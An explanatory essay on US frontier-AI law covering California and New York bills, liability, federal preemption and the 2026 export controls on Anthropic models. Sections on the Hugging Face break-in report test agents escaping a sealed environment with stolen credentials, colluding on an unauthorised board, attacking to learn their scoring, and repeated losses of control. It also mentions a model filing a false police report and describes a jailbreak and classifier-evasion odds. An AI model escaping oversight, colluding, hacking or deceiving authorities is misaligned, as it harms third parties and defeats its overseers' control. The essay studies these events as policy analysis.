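State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled. Because the definition was limited to those copies, developers of open-weight models would not have had the impossible duty of shutting down copies controlled by others.

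Before using the model for anything except training and testing, or offering it to anyone else, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally except for training and testing.

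The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were comparably grave. Help from a model did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find it elsewhere, so the bill included a version of a marginal risk test.

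SB 1047 would have let developers judge the risk of releasing a model themselves, without a licence or other official approval. The state's attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. Judges would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similar models. The comparison would have exposed a developer that was less careful than its competitors, but it would have done little if all of them were careless.

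The attorney general could have asked for damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026 and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

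Wiener argued for the bill on the grounds that governments usually wait for a new technology to do harm and then regret waiting. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it because it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

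Critics worried most about open-weight models. A developer had to consider what others might do with copies of its model, so the safest legal course might have been never to publish the weights. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care and did not apply to small developers. The critics were probably right about the most capable models, because no developer can stop a stranger from removing safeguards, but that is also the best reason to restrict the release of those models' weights.

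Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

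These objections imply different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more developers, but a law based on how models are used would exempt many uses of large models. Regulating by use also works poorly for the harms in the bill, since a criminal who wants help with a weapon does not register as a high-risk user. Newsom did agree with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

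### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and other experts for advice. Their 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and outside checks. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the same ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first one.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer above the law's compute and revenue thresholds must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its weights. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessment. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

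In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's law. It would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The amended act sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and takes effect in January 2027.

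| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million training cost | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
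| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover certain subjects, but it does not set a minimum level of safety. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes a certain simulated attack, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both then release a model that completes the attack, only the first has broken its framework. Precise promises are therefore easier to enforce than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to be vague. But a weak plan can also hurt the company. Customers, journalists and investors can compare it with competitors' plans, and a court in a later lawsuit might treat it as evidence of carelessness.

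In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. An outside group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had to publish the framework, but OpenAI had also written the disputed wording.

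The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and far less for the leading developers, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

Disclosure laws may also face a free speech challenge. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they define categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to state opinions on controversial subjects. A requirement to publish a safety framework is easier to defend as factual disclosure, because most of a framework describes the company's own tests and procedures. A developer could still argue that its view of what counts as a catastrophic risk is an opinion.

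*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but changed its position after its models broke into Hugging Face, and by August 2026 wanted a stronger law.

### How liability could deter a risky release

Liability law, unlike either state's disclosure law, can make a developer compensate victims. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test longer, add safeguards or keep the weights private.

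The most common claim is negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If $20 million of extra testing would remove a 1 percent chance of $5 billion in damage, the expected damage is $50 million, so skipping the tests is negligent. For a new frontier model, however, nobody knows whether the chance is 1 percent or a hundredth of that. At the lower figure, the expected damage is $500,000, and skipping the tests is not negligent.

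Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings, but not that its maker was careless. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both kinds of claim and also alleges negligence. Florida's attorney general included the same kinds of claims in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists two product liability claims among the suit's ten and describes them as the most consequential.

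Product liability law developed around physical goods, so it is unsettled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025, the federal judge in the Character Technologies case in Orlando allowed product claims about the app's design to proceed, but not claims about the ideas in its output. This distinction is harder to apply to a model that helps an attacker, because the harm comes from what the output contains or does.

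The strictest liability rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Whoever carries them out must pay for the damage, however careful they were. If a court applied this rule to frontier models, developers would be liable for damage no matter how much testing they had done, so they would also have to consider whether to release a model at all. So far, this is more a proposal from legal scholars than a threat companies face.

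### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

Every form of liability weakens when a disaster could cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a company can pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. Delaying a release for more safety work would cost it $500 million and cut the chance of harm by 90%. The table compares two models it might release.

| | Model with a moderate risk | Model with a catastrophic risk |
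|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without the delay | 10% | 1% |
| Damage if it happens | $8 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected damage that the delay prevents | $720 million | $4.5 billion |
| Expected payments that the delay saves the company | $720 million | $180 million |
| Is the delay worth $500 million to the public? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it worth $500 million to the company? | Yes | No |

The company delays the less dangerous model and releases the more dangerous one. Liability alone would make delaying the more dangerous model worthwhile only if the company could pay about $56 billion. A high market value would not enable it to pay, because its share price would collapse after such a disaster. The example also assumes that victims always win in court. If they win half the time, delay saves the company only $90 million on the more dangerous model and $360 million on the less dangerous one,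 so it would no longer delay either.

Real companies have other reasons to be cautious. Their executives would lose their fortunes and perhaps their freedom after a catastrophe, and many want to avoid one. But bankruptcy law limits the financial threat to a company in the cases where the harm is greatest.

Insurance could make more money available to victims, and it could give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge more for reckless releases. But Anthropic warned in its 2026 stock market filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that such losses may also be beyond insurers'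 expertise. An insurer that covers only the first $2 billion of damage will base its price on that amount. For the catastrophic model above, the fair premium would be about $20 million, although the expected damage is $5 billion.

Nuclear power had the same problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy as much private insurance as the market offers and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to about $16 billion in total. The law caps their liability at that amount, so it guarantees some compensation but leaves the public to bear the remaining cost of the worst accidents. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety, though far fewer frontier developers than reactors would share the cost.

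Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed another remedy in 2024. When a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay. However, the Supreme Court held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so a near miss that did $5 million of damage would usually support less than $50 million in punitive damages.

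### Proof, and crimes by other people

A victim also has to connect the damage to a particular model. Someone whose company network is destroyed may never find the attacker, let alone learn which model wrote the code. Even if police find the attacker, he may have used several models and a search engine. A developer that hosts its model may have logs showing whether the attacker used it, but it has no logs when the model runs on a private machine. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make their models' actions traceable.

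The next obstacle is that courts often treat an attacker's deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer that has published a report on how well its model can hack will struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. Disclosure laws can therefore make lawsuits easier, but they also give a company a reason to test less or to involve its lawyers in writing its reports.

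Much of the damage from a cyberattack may also fall outside negligence law. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in the Los Angeles area could not recover lost income unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. If an attack shut down a payment system, the same rule could prevent thousands of shops from recovering a week's lost sales. The developer would then pay for much less than the harm it had helped to cause, even if it had plenty of money.

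Liability is therefore weakest against misuse of open-weight models and works better when a company's own agents do the damage on its own computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That happened in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a supposedly sealed test and into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. They accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

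In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. The difference hardly matters for a negligence claim, because a court would look at OpenAI's precautions, not the agents' motives.

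No release rule would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the experimental models. Even SB 1047's ban exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". Its other duties might have mattered more, because they started before training and included cybersecurity, the ability to shut a model down and a 72-hour deadline for reports. SB 53 fits the incident poorly, and lawyers could dispute each of its conditions for what counts as reportable. It covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

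### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings its claims under two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant watch, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own safety framework. The state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that they caused the break-in or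 that anyone lost money, so it avoids most of the difficulties an ordinary victim would face.

Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with a right shared by a whole community. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

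The nuisance claim is more ambitious, and courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that sold opioids. OpenAI can argue that the July attack harmed one company and a few of its customers, not the public. The state can best respond by pointing to the number of incidents, which makes the danger look like a continuing practice rather than a single accident.

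OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. That is a fair objection to the choice of defendant but a weak legal defence, because a practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it. The company also cited its published technical reports and its new safeguards, including stricter isolation and more monitoring. The state replies that OpenAI failed to comply properly with a September 30 subpoena. No court has yet ruled on any of these arguments.

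The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently. In a case about surgical implants, California counted individual misleading communications and won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

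The court order could matter more than the money. If Bonta wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how to isolate, monitor and report on its tests. California would then have a safety rule for internal use that its legislature never passed, but the rule would bind only OpenAI, and a judge with no technical staff would have to supervise compliance.

In November 2026, four advocacy groups tried to go further by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that the companies "must be stopped" because they cannot control what they build. It cites incidents with models from more than one developer, including an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must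 have lost money or property. The groups must meet this condition before a judge considers the danger. An organisation can sometimes do so by showing that it diverted staff and resources to deal with the problem.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC enforces a similar federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic disclosed the inquiry to investors and warned that it could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

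The FTC has no power to approve a model before release. It can hold a company to its public promises, much as SB 53 does, and it can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but its settlements can be severe. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with improperly obtained pictures. A similar settlement with a frontier developer would in effect withdraw its model from the market, though nothing public suggests that the FTC is seeking one.

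An inquiry can influence a release long before the inquiry ends, because executives know that officials may later read what they wrote about a known danger. The FTC is part of an administration that has its own disputes with the companies, so the companies may find it hard to tell consumer protection from political pressure.

### The federal effort to displace state law

The Trump administration was trying to protect AI companies from state law while the FTC was using federal law against them. Developers complain that 50 different sets of rules would slow them down, and the administration argues that this would help China. States reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws.

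President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that aims to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list risk losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed two agencies to look for ways to preempt state rules under their existing powers, and White House staff to draft a bill for Congress.

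The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, and an instruction from the president to federal officials is none of these. A federal agency can sometimes preempt a state law with a regulation, but only if Congress gave it power over the subject. After Loper Bright, judges decide for themselves whether Congress did. The FTC's power over deceptive practices is a weak basis for striking down laws that make companies disclose more. The threat over broadband money is also limited, because a state must be able to tell from the statute what conditions come with a grant.

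The Justice Department therefore needs other constitutional arguments. One is that a state may not burden trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so it looks at least as safe from this challenge.

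In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. The department joined on xAI's side, in its first prominent case, and argued that the law violated the guarantee of equal protection. That argument has no obvious use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with discrimination.

Only Congress can settle the matter, and it has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties opposed the attempt (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and the final bill left the measure out. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development and to stop states from penalising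 developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Congress had passed no such law when California's legislators introduced SB 27 in December, though several federal bills on model release were pending.

The wording of any future federal statute will matter as much as whether it passes. If Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal disclosure duty, developers would report under one set of rules and the public would lose little. If the statute also protected developers from claims over misuse by others, it would remove much of the remaining financial pressure on companies about to release a model.

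## Export controls, from model weights to a running service, 2025–2026

In June 2026, with no federal statute on frontier models, the Trump administration used trade law to stop Anthropic from offering two new models to foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of goods, software and technology to protect national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls. It lists controlled items and decides who needs a licence to export them.

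### Exports that never leave the country

In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint. If a company in California shows a controlled blueprint to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, even though the blueprint never left California. The rule also covers source code, but not disclosures to US citizens or permanent residents.

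BIS normally publishes a rule to control something new, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for certain transactions from the moment the letter arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, usually to stop sales to particular customers, and does not make them public.

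### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion dealt mostly with chips, but it also required a licence to send most countries the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations.

The rule had large exceptions. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export their weights anywhere except countries under an arms embargo. The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for everyone. It also did not restrict hosted access, so a customer in Brazil could still use an American model through an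 app.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that a year later the Commerce Department had taken none of the formal steps to repeal it, although many accounts describe the announcement as a repeal. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. At the start of summer 2026, the department therefore had a written control on weights that it had told its staff not to enforce, and no rule on the use of hosted models.

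### From Mythos Preview to the end of the controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic reported that the model had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI (June 2026), in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", reviewed the public evidence and found that the ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. By early June about 200 companies had access, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

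On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model in the same class. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers passed requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter and did not explain why the restriction was needed.

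Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, although the letter had not told it to cut off Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials foresaw and wanted this. That reading gains support from an official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, the department used a law about foreigners to bring about a general shutdown that the law does not let it order directly.

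Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order makes sense if officials worried mainly about unknown users, because they could check the listed organisations but not everyone using a public service.

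On June 30 a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists the promises Anthropic had made in exchange, as set out in Lutnick's letter. The company would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Conditions like these would normally appear in a licence, but the government obtained them through private talks while the company's best products were off the market.

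### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 do work its safeguards should have blocked.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials also claimed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

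A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also described the technique in much more mundane terms, as essentially asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

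Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. According to Tech Policy Press, a security researcher who saw the underlying work told reporters that it was defensive research, not a jailbreak.

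Anthropic has the better evidence on what Amazon found, since it named the models and described the test, while officials published nothing. The test shows that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but it does not rule out that the same technique could get something worse out of Fable 5. A researcher who wants to prove that a safeguard fails may stop at a harmless example. Anthropic also says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders have to take its word for that. Both sides' accounts of who ignored whom rely on anonymous sources.

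In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's model-testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department treated a failure of these safeguards as an emergency, while its own testers thought highly of them. Both judgements can be right, because strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, but the government has never shown publicly that these did.

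Officials may have had another reason for the order. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that they also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. This fear would explain the order's focus on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well.

### The new classifier and its cost

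Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little guide to how well the classifier would block a new one. Repeated attempts could also succeed. If the classifier missed exactly 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent, of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. It also monitors accounts, and 100 attempts to get past a classifier would be conspicuous.

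The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When real attacks are rare, these errors can far outnumber correct blocks. For example, if one in 10,000 coding requests is malicious, a classifier might catch 99 percent of those but also block 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 99 and wrongly block 9,999, so about 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless.

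Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close to prohibited ones. A minor jailbreak then unlocks only requests within that margin. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, were of this kind. A wider margin is safer, but it blocks more legitimate work by programmers and security staff.

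### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
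| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Requires specialist knowledge | Already widely known and online |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain and high on ease, because a plain request to fix code was enough. Officials would presumably have scored both high. With a shared scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but they would have seen that they needed to test capability gain. Testing it with weaker models takes only days.

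The June proposal does not specify how to combine the scores, and the method can change how jailbreaks compare. A jailbreak that scores 1, 1, 5 and 4 out of 5 is easy and well known but nearly useless. Its average is 2.75, almost the same as the average of 3 for one that scores 4, 4, 2 and 2. Multiplying the scores instead gives 20 and 64, which makes the second about three times as severe. Multiplication seems better here, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new isn't dangerous however easy it is.

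The companies drafting the scale also sell models, so they have a reason to prefer low scores. A government that wanted to use the scale as a trigger would need its own testers to score the models.

### Is using a model an export?

The June 12 letter required a licence to export, but most of Anthropic's foreign customers only typed questions and read answers. Lawyers have considered three things that might count as the export.

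| Possible export | Fit with existing rules | Who would need clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Good | Foreign staff who can reach them, and data centres abroad |
| Dangerous outputs | Arguable | Foreign users who would receive those outputs |
| Remote use of the model | Poor | Every foreign user |

Model weights fit export controls best, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so treating weights as the controlled item would have justified an order about Anthropic's foreign engineers and little else.

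The second theory concerns the model's output. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working attack code, that code might be information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the rules already control. However, the letter restricted two whole models and did not mention outputs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary for.

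Only the third theory supports an order as broad as the one Anthropic received, and it contradicts what BIS has said for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed.

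The government could argue that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, since Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers distil its models, copying their abilities by asking them huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Giving a foreign colleague in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with Fable 5 should not count as a deemed export just because distillation is possible. The comparison is fair as a matter of law but weaker as a matter of policy, because by Anthropic's own account rival developers distil models systematically.

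The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That is only moderate evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The department would have had a much stronger case in June if the bill had been law by then.

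### The provisions in the letter

The letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fits it well. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That concern is reasonable given Mythos 5's hacking abilities. But the letter covered every foreigner in every country, including Canadian programmers, which is much broader than the risk the regulation addresses.

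The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows interim controls and names a letter to one company as an example, which helps the government. However, the section applies to technologies the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who could restore access.

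At the July hearing, Kessler said that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter (S&P Global (2026)). One department can therefore impose a licence requirement overnight, but a company that wants an export licence has to satisfy several, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications.

The secrecy made all of this harder to contest. Daniel Bernstein could read the encryption rules he fought in the 1990s, even though they were vague. Anthropic received a private letter with no reasons and no criteria for getting the order lifted, and the public saw the text only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before such an order, to have it sent to congressional committees within 48 hours, and to make emergency orders expire after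 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. The written finding would have mattered most in June, while the expiry date would have had no direct effect because the controls lasted only 18 days.

### Limited court review, and the Legion lawsuit

A company that challenges such a letter in court is unlikely to succeed. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute throw in American football.

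Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The talks took less than three weeks, while a lawsuit might have taken months. The law firm HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider the same course. Negotiating is sensible for each company, but it means courts seldom rule on the limits of the government's power.

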